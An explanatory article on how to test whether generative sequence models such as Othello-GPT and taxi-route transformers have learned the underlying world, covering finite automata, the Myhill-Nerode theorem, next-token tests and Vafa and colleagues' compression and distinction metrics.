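# Measuring the coherence of world models implicit in generative sequence models

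## Sequence models, finite automata and what it means to recover a world

A sequence model is a computer program that gives a probability to each possible next item in a sequence, given the items so far. Large language models are sequence models whose items are words and pieces of words, but the items can also be moves in a board game or turns on a drive through a city. If a model trained on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides gives valid directions between pairs of places that never appeared together in its training data, has it learned the street map?

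*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why it would be useful for a model to recover the map from the rides alone. Building a navigation tool usually means mapping every street and intersection, then running a search algorithm over the map. A model that had learned the map from the rides would supply both the map and the routes without any surveying. Scientists who train sequence models on proteins, genes or molecules have a similar hope, in fields where the full rules are unknown. Researchers call whatever such a model has learned of the underlying rules its world model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) defines the term as a representation or mapping of a world, ideally a homomorphism, which is a mapping that preserves structure. For example, if going north from one corner leads to another, the same step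 in the model leads from its counterpart of the first corner to its counterpart of the second.

The model is trained on sequences of items called tokens, without a map. The training method is called next-token prediction. A training program feeds the model the beginning of a sequence, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (its stored numbers) to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over many thousands or millions of sequences. Nearly all the models discussed below are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the numbers at one position draw on those at earlier positions. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last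 layer's numbers at the latest position. The numbers inside the layers are called activations.

### Describing a world as a finite automaton

Judging whether a model has learned a world requires an exact description of that world. The tokens already given form a prefix, and a string of tokens that could follow them is a continuation. A sequence is valid if the rules of the true world allow it. The state is everything about the present situation that affects which continuations are valid. For a taxi, the state is its current location and destination, but not the route it has taken.

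A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, puts this into mathematical form. It has five parts: a finite set Q of states, a finite set Σ of tokens, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that fixes the next state for each state and token. "Deterministic" means that the state and the token together leave no choice about what comes next. Vafa and colleagues simplify the picture by allowing a single reject state, which nothing ever leaves, and counting every other state as accepting. A sequence is then valid exactly when the automaton, starting from q₀ and reading the tokens one by one, does not end up in the reject state. They write Lᵂ(q) for the language accepted from state q: the set of all non-empty continuations that are valid from there. (The W stands for the world.)

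A street network fits this description with little effort. Each intersection is a point, each street is an arrow with a compass direction, and at most one arrow leaves a given intersection in a given direction, so a direction fixes the next intersection. A ride in the taxi data consists of an origin, a destination, a string of directions and an end token. Since the end token is valid only at the destination, the state has to be a pair, the current intersection and the destination. The map of Manhattan that Vafa and colleagues used has 4,580 intersections, and they count 4,580² + 1 accepting states, about 21 million, the extra one being the state after the end token. (The count passes over the first moments of a sequence, when the automaton is still reading the origin and destination.)

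The board game Othello works the same way. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The tokens are the 60 squares that are empty at the start. The state is the colour of every disc on the board and whose turn it is. Different openings can lead to the same state, and the order of the earlier moves then has no effect on which moves are valid.

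The seating puzzle is a less obvious case because nothing in it moves. Three people sit in three seats, and each token is a whole statement, such as "A is in seat 1". The state is the set of seating arrangements consistent with every statement so far. At the start there are six. "A is in seat 1" leaves two, and in both B and C sit side by side. The statement "B is two seats away from C" would have been valid as an opening statement, but it is now invalid because it would leave no arrangements, which is the reject state.

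### A game small enough to write out

Vafa and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simplified form of Connect Four. Two players take turns dropping disks into the columns of an upright grid. A player may choose any column that is not full, and play continues until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. Each token is a column number. The colour of the disks does not affect which moves are valid, so the state is just the number of disks in each column.

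Their version has seven columns. With two columns of height 2, every complete game lasts four moves and all the states fit in a table. In the table, (1,0) means one disk in column 1 and none in column 2.

| State | Prefixes that lead to it | Valid next tokens | Continuations that fill the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | the empty prefix | 1, 2 | 1122, 1212, 1221, 2112, 2121, 2211 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1, 2 | 122, 212, 221 |
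| (0,1) | 2 | 1, 2 | 112, 121, 211 |
| (2,0) | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| (1,1) | 12, 21 | 1, 2 | 12, 21 |
| (0,2) | 22 | 1 | 11 |
| (2,1) | 112, 121, 211 | 2 | 2 |
| (1,2) | 122, 212, 221 | 1 | 1 |
| (2,2) | the six complete games | none | none |

There are nineteen valid prefixes, counting the empty one, but only nine states. To make valid moves, a player needs to remember only the current state.

### The Myhill-Nerode theorem

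The states in the table come from looking at the board, but a sequence model is given only strings such as 1221. It therefore matters that the strings alone determine the states. This is a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved independently in the late 1950s; one of the original sources is Nerode (1958), *Linear automaton transformations*.

Let L be the set of valid sequences. Two prefixes s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. In symbols:

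s₁ ≡ s₂ if and only if, for every continuation x, s₁x ∈ L ⇔ s₂x ∈ L.

This relation sorts all strings into equivalence classes. Two strings are in the same class if exactly the same continuations turn them into strings in L. According to the theorem, a DFA for L exists if and only if the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such DFA has exactly one state per class. The standard example of a set with no DFA is correctly nested brackets of unlimited depth, because each depth needs its own class.

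The proof builds the automaton directly. The University of Chicago lecture notes *CMSC 28000 — Lecture 11* use the classes as states and define the transitions by δ([x], a) = [xa], so the token a leads from the class of x to the class of xa. This transition does not depend on which member of the class is chosen, because if x and y are in the same class, xa and ya are too. If some continuation were valid after xa but not after ya, then a followed by that continuation would be valid after x but not after y, so x and y would not be equivalent.

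In the small game, the prefixes 12 and 21 are equivalent. Each leaves one free place in each column, so the valid continuations after either are 1, 2, 12 and 21. The prefixes 1 and 2 allow the same next tokens, since both columns are still open, but they are not equivalent because their valid two-token continuations differ. The continuation 11 is valid after 2, giving 211, but invalid after 1, since 111 would put three disks into a column that holds two. Similarly, 22 is valid after 1 but invalid after 2. Vafa and colleagues build their tests on the shortest continuations that are valid from one state and invalid from another, which they call the Myhill-Nerode boundary.

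The theorem also allows the empty continuation. No token can validly follow either the complete game 1122 or the invalid string 111, so only the empty continuation distinguishes them, because 1122 is itself valid and 111 is not. The game therefore has ten classes, the nine in the table and one for all invalid strings. Lᵂ(q) excludes the empty continuation, which makes no difference as long as one compares only states that valid prefixes can reach.

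### Recovery and coherence

A sequence model can now stand beside the automaton. The model accepts a continuation after a prefix s if it gives every token of the continuation, in turn, a probability above zero. Write Lᵐ(s) for the set of continuations that it accepts. Vafa and colleagues define recovery as follows: a model recovers the world W if

Lᵐ(s) = Lᵂ(q) for every accepting state q and every prefix s that leads to q.

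In words, after every valid prefix the model accepts all the valid continuations and no others. Trained models almost never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the definition needs a threshold. Vafa and colleagues use 0.01 for their main results, counting any token with a probability below 1% as rejected.

The definition does not depend on how the model divides its probability among the valid tokens, so two taxi models can favour quite different routes and both recover the map. But it requires the model to accept every valid move, including pointless ones. Training data from expert games or shortest routes contain few pointless moves, so a model that has learned to imitate such data may assign some valid moves probabilities below the threshold for reasons that have little to do with how well it has learned the rules.

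Recovery also constrains how a model treats different prefixes. In the small game it must accept 1, 2, 12 and 21 after the prefix 12, and the same four after 21. Imagine a model that does this after 12 but accepts only 1 and 12 after 21. Every continuation it accepts is valid, and yet no single board position accounts for its behaviour. In this literature a model is "coherent" if it behaves as though one consistent automaton lay behind its outputs, and this one does not. (Strictly speaking, a larger automaton with separate states for 12 and 21 would fit it. What cannot fit it is an automaton whose states are positions on the board.)

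A model can be coherent and still have the wrong world, as it would if it always moved as though the columns were three disks high. Vafa and colleagues' wording does not distinguish coherence from recovery, since they measure models against the true automaton and call the ones that do badly incoherent. Readers could also take "incoherent" to mean that there is a garbled map somewhere inside the model. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, resist that reading because a model's behaviour underdetermines the mechanisms that produced it.

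### The two tests in use before 2024

Nobody can check every continuation after every prefix, so researchers use partial tests. One is the next-token test, which gives a model many valid prefixes and measures how often its most probable next token is valid.

The test goes back to *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), in which Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained transformers on up to 200,000 games, with each move written as a starting square followed by an ending square, such as f1b5. They then gave a model 51 to 100 moves of a game it had not seen, added the starting square of the player's actual next move, and checked whether the model's top prediction was a legal ending square. In their example, a white bishop on f1 can legally reach five squares. If the model predicts g1 instead, it has probably lost track of what kind of piece is on f1, since bishops can't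 move sideways. With the full training set, the prediction was legal 97.7% of the time, compared with 74.0% with only 15,000 training games.

Toshniwal and colleagues read this as evidence that transformers can learn to track the pieces and predict legal moves, given enough data. In the same experiment, they also checked predictions beyond the top one. If a piece had five legal ending squares, for example, they counted how many of the model's top five predictions were legal. The best-trained of the plain models scored 85.6% on this measure. They attribute the gap to the training games, which show the moves people find worth making and seldom the other legal ones. That is a fair explanation, but it means that a valid top prediction is rather weak evidence about which other moves a model would accept.

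A state probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict the true state from the activations of a model that has already been trained. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied this method to Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on move lists alone, using 20 million random games for one version and human championship games for another. The top next-token prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the random-game model, 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memory of particular games could not explain the result. They also removed from the training data every game that opened on one of the four possible first squares, about a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

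They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, hardly better than its 26.7% error on a network with random weights. A probe with one extra layer had an error of 1.7% for the model trained on random games and 9.4% for the championship model, against 25.4% for the random network. The random network is a useful baseline because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a follow-up that used the same trained model, reported linear representations despite the failure of the first linear probes. (*Emergent* here means that nobody had built the board into the model.)

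A probe might detect information that the model never uses. To rule this out, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then checked whether the model's predicted moves suited the altered board. The predictions mostly did, with an average of 0.12 moves wrongly included or omitted per position, compared with 2.68 when the unaltered predictions were scored against the altered board. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game can produce. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT maintains a representation of the board that causally affects its predictions.

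This is stronger evidence than legal moves alone, but it doesn't directly test recovery, which is defined by the continuations a model accepts rather than by its activations. A probe could correctly read one disk in each column after both 12 and 21 even if the model accepted different continuations after the two sequences.

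## Why valid next moves do not show that the world was learned

Recovery compares whole sets of continuations, some of them thousands of tokens long. The next-token test looks only one token ahead, and there is a good reason to hope that this is enough. Vafa and colleagues say that a model m satisfies exact next-token prediction if

m(a | s) > 0 ⇔ δ(q, a) ≠ q_reject

for every accepting state q, every prefix s that leads to q and every token a. Here m(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to the token a after the prefix s. Their Proposition 2.3 states that a model recovers its world if and only if it satisfies this condition.

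A model that accepts exactly the valid continuations also accepts exactly the valid next tokens, because a single token is a continuation of length one. For the converse, suppose the model accepts exactly the valid next tokens after every valid prefix, and let a₁a₂…aₖ be any continuation of a valid prefix s. Nothing leaves the reject state, so the continuation is valid exactly when every token in it is valid. The model accepts the continuation exactly when it gives every token a probability above zero. If every token is valid, each one follows a valid prefix, so the model accepts them all. If some token is invalid, the first such token also follows a valid prefix, so the model rejects it and therefore the whole continuation.

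(Even exact recovery settles only which moves are possible. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) points out that when several agents act with hidden intentions, a model can get this right without having separated the workings of the environment from the agents' plans.)

The proposition concerns every token after every prefix, whereas the next-token test checks only the model's top-ranked token after a sample of prefixes. More importantly, the proposition has no approximate version, and a model can choose a valid token about 99% of the time while having learned nothing about the world.

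### A model that ignores the board

Vafa and colleagues use a game in which players drop disks into seven columns to show that a model can choose valid moves without tracking the board. Their example model gives every column a probability of 1/7 on every turn, regardless of earlier moves. A move is invalid only if its column is full, so if each column holds 1,000 disks, all the model's moves are valid until at least 1,000 disks have been played.

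A state consists of seven heights, each between 0 and 1,000. Of the 1,001 possible heights for a column, 1,000 leave room for another disk. The share of states in which no column is full is therefore

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%.

The model can pass the next-token test without having learned the game because the board is so tall. With columns of height 6, as in the ordinary game, the share would be (6/7)⁷, or about 34%, and the model would clearly fail.

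This calculation counts each possible board once. Nearly full boards come up more often in actual games, since every game ends on one. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the first column typically fills after about 6,700 of the 7,000 moves, and the ignorant model would pick a valid column about 98.5% of the time, which is slightly worse but would still look like near mastery.

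The model is coherent in the sense given earlier, because an automaton with a single state describes it perfectly. It behaves as though the columns could never fill up. The true game has 1001⁷ (about 10²¹) valid states, and the model treats them all as the same state.

### The interior and the boundary

The ignorant model does well because most pairs of boards allow the same moves for a long time. Vafa and colleagues make this precise with two sets. For states q₁ and q₂, the Myhill-Nerode interior contains the continuations that are valid from both:

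MNI(q₁, q₂) = Lᵂ(q₁) ∩ Lᵂ(q₂).

The Myhill-Nerode boundary contains the continuations a₁a₂…aₖ that are valid from q₁ but not from q₂, and that stay in the interior until their last token:

MNB(q₁, q₂) = { a₁…aₖ ∈ Lᵂ(q₁) \ Lᵂ(q₂) : a₁…aⱼ ∈ MNI(q₁, q₂) for every j < k }.

In the game with two columns of height 2, the valid continuations after the prefix 1 are 1, 2, 12, 21, 22, 122, 212 and 221. After the prefix 2, they are 1, 2, 11, 12, 21, 112, 121 and 211. The interior consists of the continuations in both lists, which are 1, 2, 12 and 21.

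Four continuations are valid after 1 and invalid after 2, namely 22, 122, 212 and 221. The boundary consists of the first three. It excludes 221 because the first two tokens, 22, already distinguish the states. The continuations on the boundary differ in length, so "shortest" here means that none of them would still distinguish the states without its last token. The order of the states also matters. The boundary from prefix 2 to prefix 1 is 11, 121 and 211.

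No continuation of length one appears on either boundary, so a test that looks one token ahead can't distinguish these two boards.

Every string of up to 999 moves is valid from both the empty tall board and the same board with one disk in column 1. Of the 7¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000, only the one that plays column 1 every time distinguishes them. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the point with two less similar boards that have the same valid next moves. The shortest continuation on their boundary has length 4 and the longest has length 30. They put the number of continuations of length 29 in the interior at about 8.8 × 10²⁷, but this can't be right, since seven columns allow only 7²⁹ such strings, about 3.2 × 10²⁴. The error does not affect the argument that a model can treat two states with a large interior as the same and almost never produce an invalid move as a result.

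The boundary metrics therefore measure what share of the real differences between two states appear in a model's predictions, and what share of the differences in its predictions are real. A model that predicts the same moves in every state scores zero on the first measure, however tall the columns are.

### What positive examples can teach

So far the argument concerns what a test can detect. E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) studies what a learner can find out from valid sequences alone, which is also the position of a model in training. The learner receives strings one at a time from an unknown language, defined as a set of strings, and guesses the language after each one. Every string in the language eventually appears, in any order, and no string from outside it ever does. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, the guess is correct and never changes.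 A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever the order of the strings.

Gold proved that the regular languages (those recognized by a DFA) are not learnable in this sense. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) presents the proof in a general form, and it fits the disk game well. Suppose a learner sees stretches of valid play and has to work out how tall the columns are. The height could be 1, 2, 3 and so on, or unlimited.

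A hostile teacher can make any learning strategy fail on some candidate language. The teacher repeats the sequences that are valid at height 1 until the learner guesses "height 1", then adds the sequences that need height 2, waits for the guess to change, and goes on to height 3. If the learner keeps up forever, the teacher eventually shows every possible sequence, so the true language is the one with no height limit, and the learner never settles on it. If the learner stops keeping up, perhaps by guessing "no limit" too early, the teacher stays at the current height forever, and the learner is wrong about the language with that height limit.

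Invalid examples would make a large difference. Gold's abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, contrasts learning from valid strings alone with learning when told whether each string belongs to the language. Even the context-sensitive languages, a much larger class, are learnable in the second setting. In the disk game, one rejected move into a full column would reveal the height. Next-token training on recorded games or taxi rides supplies no invalid examples.

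Johnson stresses that the theorem is about classes of languages. No single language is unlearnable in Gold's sense, since a learner who always guesses that language will be right. The theorem holds for every learner, whatever its biases or memory, but only if the class is rich enough. Finite classes are always learnable. For example, if the columns are known to hold at most 1,000 disks, the learner can guess the smallest height that fits the examples and will eventually be right. Automata with a bounded number of states are also learnable, because only finitely many of them exist for a given set of tokens. However, a finite class does not guarantee that some fixed number of examples will always be enough.

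Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, conclude from Gold that the most one can hope for is soundness, which means that the model never produces an invalid next move, though it may leave out valid ones. This is correct about all regular languages at once, but too strong about Othello or Manhattan, because each is one fixed world with a known bound on its size.

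*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a more hopeful result by keeping Gold's setting but changing the task. The learner must produce new strings that belong to the language, but doesn't have to identify the language. The true language is one of a countable list of candidates, all of them infinite, and the learner can check whether any string belongs to any candidate. As in Gold's setting, every string of the true language eventually appears, and nobody tells the learner whether its answers are right. Under these assumptions, one algorithm works for every such list. After finitely many steps, every string it produces is new and belongs to the true language.

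One of their examples uses whole numbers in place of strings. The unknown language is a sequence of equally spaced numbers that either has a first number or runs forever in both directions. Gold's argument shows that no learner can identify every language in this class. But a learner who has seen 7 and 11 can safely answer 15, then 19, then 23, without ever finding out whether the sequence has a first number.

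The general algorithm works down the list of candidates and drops those that the examples contradict. A surviving candidate is critical if it is a subset of every survivor earlier in the list. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the true language becomes critical after finitely many examples and remains so, and that any critical candidate later in the list is a subset of it. If the algorithm takes strings from the last critical candidate it has reached, those strings will therefore eventually all belong to the true language. However, they may come from an ever narrower part of it. Similarly, a taxi model that had learned only a few avenues could still make only valid moves.

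Neither theorem predicts what a particular network will do. Gold assumes an adversarial teacher, whereas training data usually come from a stable source whose frequencies are informative. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner consults an explicit list of candidates, which no transformer has, and their theorem for infinite lists does not limit how long success takes. The theorems still show that a learner can, in principle, produce valid strings forever without identifying the language they come from.

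### Whether real training data rule out the ignorant model

An obvious objection is that all these cases are contrived. Training rewards accurate probabilities, not valid moves as such, so a model that still gives full columns a probability of 1/7 at the end of every game needlessly loses accuracy. Complete games contain the information it lacks, since no column ever receives a 1,001st disk.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives mathematical support for this reply. It considers recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and update a working memory. A small program called a distinguisher reads a prefix and the next k tokens, then classifies the continuation as real or model-generated. It might check, for instance, whether a disk has gone into a full column. If it succeeds noticeably often, one can use it to reweight the model's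 probabilities and lower the next-token loss. So if a network already has nearly the lowest loss for its size, and a slightly larger network would do little better, no such program can distinguish its continuations from real ones very well. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising the loss at suitable sizes yields, with probability at least 0.9, a model that no distinguisher of bounded size can tell from the training data by more than a chosen margin ε.

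This is a strong result, and it counts against the idea that next-token training can teach only what happens one step ahead. But the margin is an average over prefixes drawn from the training distribution. In the tall game under random play, the ignorant model's next moves differ from real ones by only about 1.5% on average, so it would pass with a margin of 2% when k = 1. Its loss would be only about 1% above the best possible. The guarantee also doesn't extend to prefixes that the training data rarely contain, such as a taxi ride after several forced wrong turns. And if the data leave out most of the valid moves, a model can match the data without recovering the world.

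Better data would help in many cases, but not all. In *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) suppose that the learner sees the full list of valid next tokens at every prefix of every example. They prove that learning DFAs is still computationally hard, including for neural networks, if certain standard cryptographic problems are hard.

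Their construction uses a hidden rule that sorts strings of N zeros and ones into good and bad. The first N tokens can be anything. One more token follows, which can always be 1 but can be 0 only if the string is good. A model that always picks 1 would score 100% on the next-token test, higher than the ignorant model on the tall board, without having learned anything about the rule. The theorem therefore shows that a model can get a perfect score for its top predictions even if it has learned nothing about the only part that was hard to learn. It doesn't show that Manhattan is unlearnable, because there is no reason to think that street grids contain ciphers.

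### What an experiment has to show

Whether a given network has learned its world therefore has to be tested, and a useful experiment has to reveal what the network has not learned. It has to follow continuations far enough to reach the boundary, and check which valid moves the model rejects and which invalid ones it accepts, as well as its most probable token. It should compare prefixes that lead to the same state, including some that would be rare in training. A simple safeguard is to run the same test on a model like the uniform one, because a high score means little if that model gets one too.

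The length of the continuations tested can by itself change the result for a real model. Vafa and colleagues checked how often a transformer trained on random routes through Manhattan treats two prefixes alike when they lead to the same state. The score was 100% with one-token continuations but 50% with the full boundary. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 98% on the full-boundary check, although both models almost always predict a valid next move.

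## The compression and distinction tests

The two tests from Vafa and colleagues compare different kinds of prefix pairs. The compression test takes two prefixes that lead to the same state and checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two prefixes that lead to different states and checks whether the model correctly identifies which continuations are valid after one but not the other. Because a model has no list of states and only assigns probabilities after prefixes, both tests need a way to determine from those probabilities which continuations it accepts.

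### Scoring a pair of prefixes

For two prefixes s₁ and s₂, the model's boundary contains the continuations that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂, and whose shorter beginnings it accepts after both:

MNBᵐ(s₁, s₂) = { x₁…xₖ ∈ Lᵐ(s₁) \ Lᵐ(s₂) : x₁…xⱼ ∈ Lᵐ(s₁) ∩ Lᵐ(s₂) for every j < k }.

This is the definition of the true boundary with "accepted by the model" in place of "valid". If s₁ leads to the state q₁ and s₂ leads to q₂, two fractions compare the two boundaries. Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces:

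recall = |MNB(q₁, q₂) ∩ (Lᵐ(s₁) \ Lᵐ(s₂))| / |MNB(q₁, q₂)|.

Boundary precision is the share of the model's boundary that is real:

precision = |MNBᵐ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (Lᵂ(q₁) \ Lᵂ(q₂))| / |MNBᵐ(s₁, s₂)|.

Vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. Neither fraction includes continuations that the model correctly accepts after both prefixes, so a large interior can't inflate the scores.

The game with two columns of height 2 is small enough to work through. The true boundary from prefix 1 to prefix 2 is 22, 122 and 212. Suppose a model correctly accepts 1, 2, 12 and 21 after both prefixes, but makes some mistakes with longer continuations and with 11:

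| Continuation | Valid after 1 | Valid after 2 | Accepted after 1 | Accepted after 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 122 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 212 | yes | no | no | no |
| 11 | no | yes | yes | no |

The model reproduces two of the three continuations on the true boundary, 22 and 122, so its recall is 2/3. Its own boundary contains 22, 122 and 11. The first two are real differences, but 11 is not valid after prefix 1, so the model's precision is also 2/3.

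The order of the prefixes affects the result. From prefix 2 to prefix 1, the true boundary is 11, 121 and 211. If the model correctly accepts 121 and 211 after prefix 2 and rejects them after prefix 1, its recall in this direction is again 2/3. Its precision is now 1, because its mistakes with 11 count only as a missed difference.

Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. For example, a model could accept every valid continuation after prefix 1 and reject everything after prefix 2. Its recall would be perfect, because it accepts 22, 122 and 212 after prefix 1 but not after prefix 2. But its precision would be 0, because its boundary consists of the single tokens 1 and 2, both of which are valid after both prefixes.

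### Why one continuation decides a compression score

When both prefixes lead to the same state, no continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other, so the true boundary is empty. Recall would require dividing by zero, so Vafa and colleagues report only precision for the compression test. In the precision formula, the set Lᵂ(q₁) \ Lᵂ(q₂) is empty, which makes the numerator 0. If the model's boundary contains any continuations, precision is 0. If the model's boundary is empty, as it should be, the fraction is 0/0, and they set precision to 1.

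Each pair of prefixes therefore scores either 0 or 1. The pair scores 0 if the model accepts even one continuation after s₁ that it rejects after s₂, no matter how many others it treats the same way.

The model from the earlier example accepts 1, 2, 12 and 21 after the prefix 12, but only 1 and 12 after the equivalent prefix 21. The continuations 2 and 21 both separate the prefixes, but the model's boundary from 12 to 21 contains only 2, because 21 begins with 2, which already separates them. The pair scores 0, so the model fails even though it never accepts an invalid move.

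The same pair scores 1 in the opposite order, because the model accepts nothing after 21 that it rejects after 12. If the boundary from s₁ to s₂ is empty, the model accepts every continuation after s₂ that it accepts after s₁, but it may also accept others after s₂. A full check of whether the model treats two prefixes alike would require testing both directions.

The compression test also doesn't check the model's continuations against the true rules, so a model that makes the same mistakes after both prefixes passes. The uniform model from the tall disk game treats all prefixes alike, which gives it a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of 0. A high compression score is therefore weak evidence of a coherent world model without the distinction scores.

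### Running the tests on a map

To apply the compression test to taxi routes, Vafa and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose a state at random, meaning a current intersection and a destination. Every such pair is equally likely, however rare it is in the training data.
2. Choose a number of moves at random, leaving enough to reach the destination in fewer than 100 moves overall.
3. From the current intersection, take two different random walks of that length backwards along the streets. Read forwards, each is a route that ends at the chosen intersection. Together with its origin and the shared destination, it forms a prefix.
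4. Draw 30 complete continuations from the model after the first prefix, never choosing a token with a probability below 1%.
5. Check the probability that the model gives to every token of these continuations after the second prefix. If any is below 1%, the pair scores 0. Otherwise it scores 1.
6. Average over the pairs of prefixes for each state, then over the states.

They also use only prefixes in which the model gives every token a probability above 1%, so the test does not start from routes that the model would reject. The check in step 5 includes the end token, as Beckmann and colleagues note.

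The test samples continuations because there are far too many to check. The median intersection on the map has two outgoing streets, and with two choices per move there are about a trillion routes of 40 moves. One separating continuation is enough to prove that a pair fails, but a random sample can't prove that a pair passes, because it may miss a separating continuation. The measured compression score is therefore an upper bound on the score that a complete check would give, apart from random variation in which states are sampled.

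The bound is looser when the separating continuations are rarer. If they make up 10% of what the model produces after the first prefix, 30 draws will include none of them about 4% of the time, but if they make up 1%, that rises to about 74%. When Vafa and colleagues raised the number of draws from 10 to 30 for their model trained on shortest routes, its score fell from 14% to 10%, a change about the size of the standard error.

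The test is lenient in what it samples, but its scoring is strict because a single failed check fails the pair. Thirty continuations of 40 tokens each amount to 1,200 checks. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, only about 30% of pairs would pass. A compression score of 50% could therefore come from a model with two entirely different maps for half of the pairs, or from one that makes occasional errors on long routes. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the Manhattan model's failures arise during the continuations, not at the point where the two prefixes end.

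For the distinction test, Vafa and colleagues choose two different states at random and make a prefix for each in the same way. Sequences in the true boundary can be very long, so they check all continuations of up to five tokens and keep the shortest ones that are valid from the first state and invalid from the second. Recall is the fraction of these that the model accepts after the first prefix and rejects after the second.

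To measure precision, they sample 30 continuations from the model after the first prefix. If the model rejects a continuation after the second prefix, they cut it off after the first rejected token and add the result to the model's boundary. Precision is the share of these sequences that are valid from the first state and invalid from the second. They report averages over 1,000 pairs of states.

The limit of five tokens is a practical choice. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (2025) proves that if any string distinguishes two states of an automaton with n states, some string of length at most n − 2 does. Manhattan has about 21 million states, so this bound is too large to be useful. Vafa and colleagues found similar results with limits above five.

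The limit still affects what the recall score covers. Two taxis at the same intersection, with different destinations that are both more than five moves away, have the same valid turns and differ only in where they may end their rides, so no continuation of five tokens can distinguish them. Since most randomly chosen destinations are far away, recall on the map mainly tests whether a model has learned the streets around the taxi, and seldom whether it has kept track of the destination.

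Othello requires a different way of finding prefixes, because it is hard to work backwards from a random board. Vafa and colleagues simulate 1,000 random games and look for boards that at least two of them reach. Random games seldom share a board after the first ten moves or so, so this version of the compression test mostly covers openings. For the distinction test, they take two different boards from games of the same length. They estimate the true boundary and the model's boundary by sampling 30 complete games for each.

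### Choosing what counts as accepted

Acceptance needs a threshold because a neural network never gives a token zero probability. It computes probabilities by exponentiating a score for each token and dividing by the total, and an exponential is never zero. Without a threshold, every trained network would accept every continuation after every prefix, and so would score 100% for compression and 0% for recall, like the uniform model.

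The threshold applies to each token separately, not to the whole continuation. The model still accepts a route of 50 turns, each with a probability of one half, even though the route's total probability is about one in 10¹⁵.

Lowering the threshold makes a model accept more continuations after every prefix. Differences between prefixes that lead to the same state tend to disappear, which raises the compression score, but real differences between states disappear as well, which lowers the recall. The taxi models showed this trade-off when Vafa and colleagues varied the threshold. A threshold that is too high makes a model reject valid continuations. For example, a perfect predictor of random turns might give each of four streets a probability of about 25%, so a threshold of 30% would reject all of them.

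With any fixed threshold, a small difference in probability can also change the test result. Suppose a model gives the token 2 a probability of 2% after the prefix 12 and 0.8% after 21. With a threshold of 1%, the pair fails the compression test. This token causes no failure at a threshold of 5%, where the model rejects it after both prefixes, or at 0.1%, where the model accepts it after both. Probabilities of 2% and 90% are much further apart, but they count as alike at the 1% threshold.

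Vafa and colleagues also tried two rules borrowed from methods of generating text. Under top-k acceptance, a model accepts its k most probable tokens. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues use a similar idea to compare language models, treating two sets of next-token probabilities as equivalent if they have the same r most probable tokens. A fixed k suits a map poorly because intersections differ in their number of outgoing streets. With k = 2, even a perfect model must accept an invalid token where only one is valid, and reject a valid token where three are valid.

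Top-p acceptance takes tokens from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds p, say 99%. If one turn is almost certain, the model accepts only that turn, and if four are equally likely, it accepts all four. The model can still reject a valid turn if it falls in the least probable 1%.

Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold "ad hoc", and the theory gives no reason to prefer 1% to 0.1%. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026) suggest a less arbitrary approach in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*. They define a language model's truncated support as the set of complete strings it can generate under a given sampling rule, such as top-k or top-p. Acceptance then depends on what the model can generate under that rule. If people use a taxi model with top-p sampling at 99%, the same setting is a natural choice for the test.

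Balogh and Jelasity avoid the choice by testing soundness, which requires only a rule for picking the next move. But their test can't show which valid moves a model leaves out.

### Unlikely moves and impossible moves

A more serious objection to the acceptance rule is that a model trained on expert play may reject a legal move merely because experts avoid it. Balogh and Jelasity say that next-token training on strong chess games does not let a model distinguish illegal moves from strategically bad ones. This is slightly too strong, since human games contain some blunders but no illegal moves. But the training signal that separates the two is weak, especially for moves so bad that nobody plays them.

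The objection applies most directly to distinction recall. Suppose a continuation on the true boundary takes a taxi three blocks farther from its destination. A model trained on shortest routes will correctly assign it a low probability after either prefix. The model then misses a real difference between the two states, even if it has learned which streets exist.

Lowering the threshold partly tests this explanation. If a model gives legal but wasteful turns a probability of 0.01% and impossible ones far less, a threshold between the two should recover the missing differences. Recall for Vafa and colleagues' shortest-path model stayed below 30% at every threshold they tried, from 10% to 0.0001%. Preference alone is therefore unlikely to explain the model's low score, though a single threshold may not suit every intersection.

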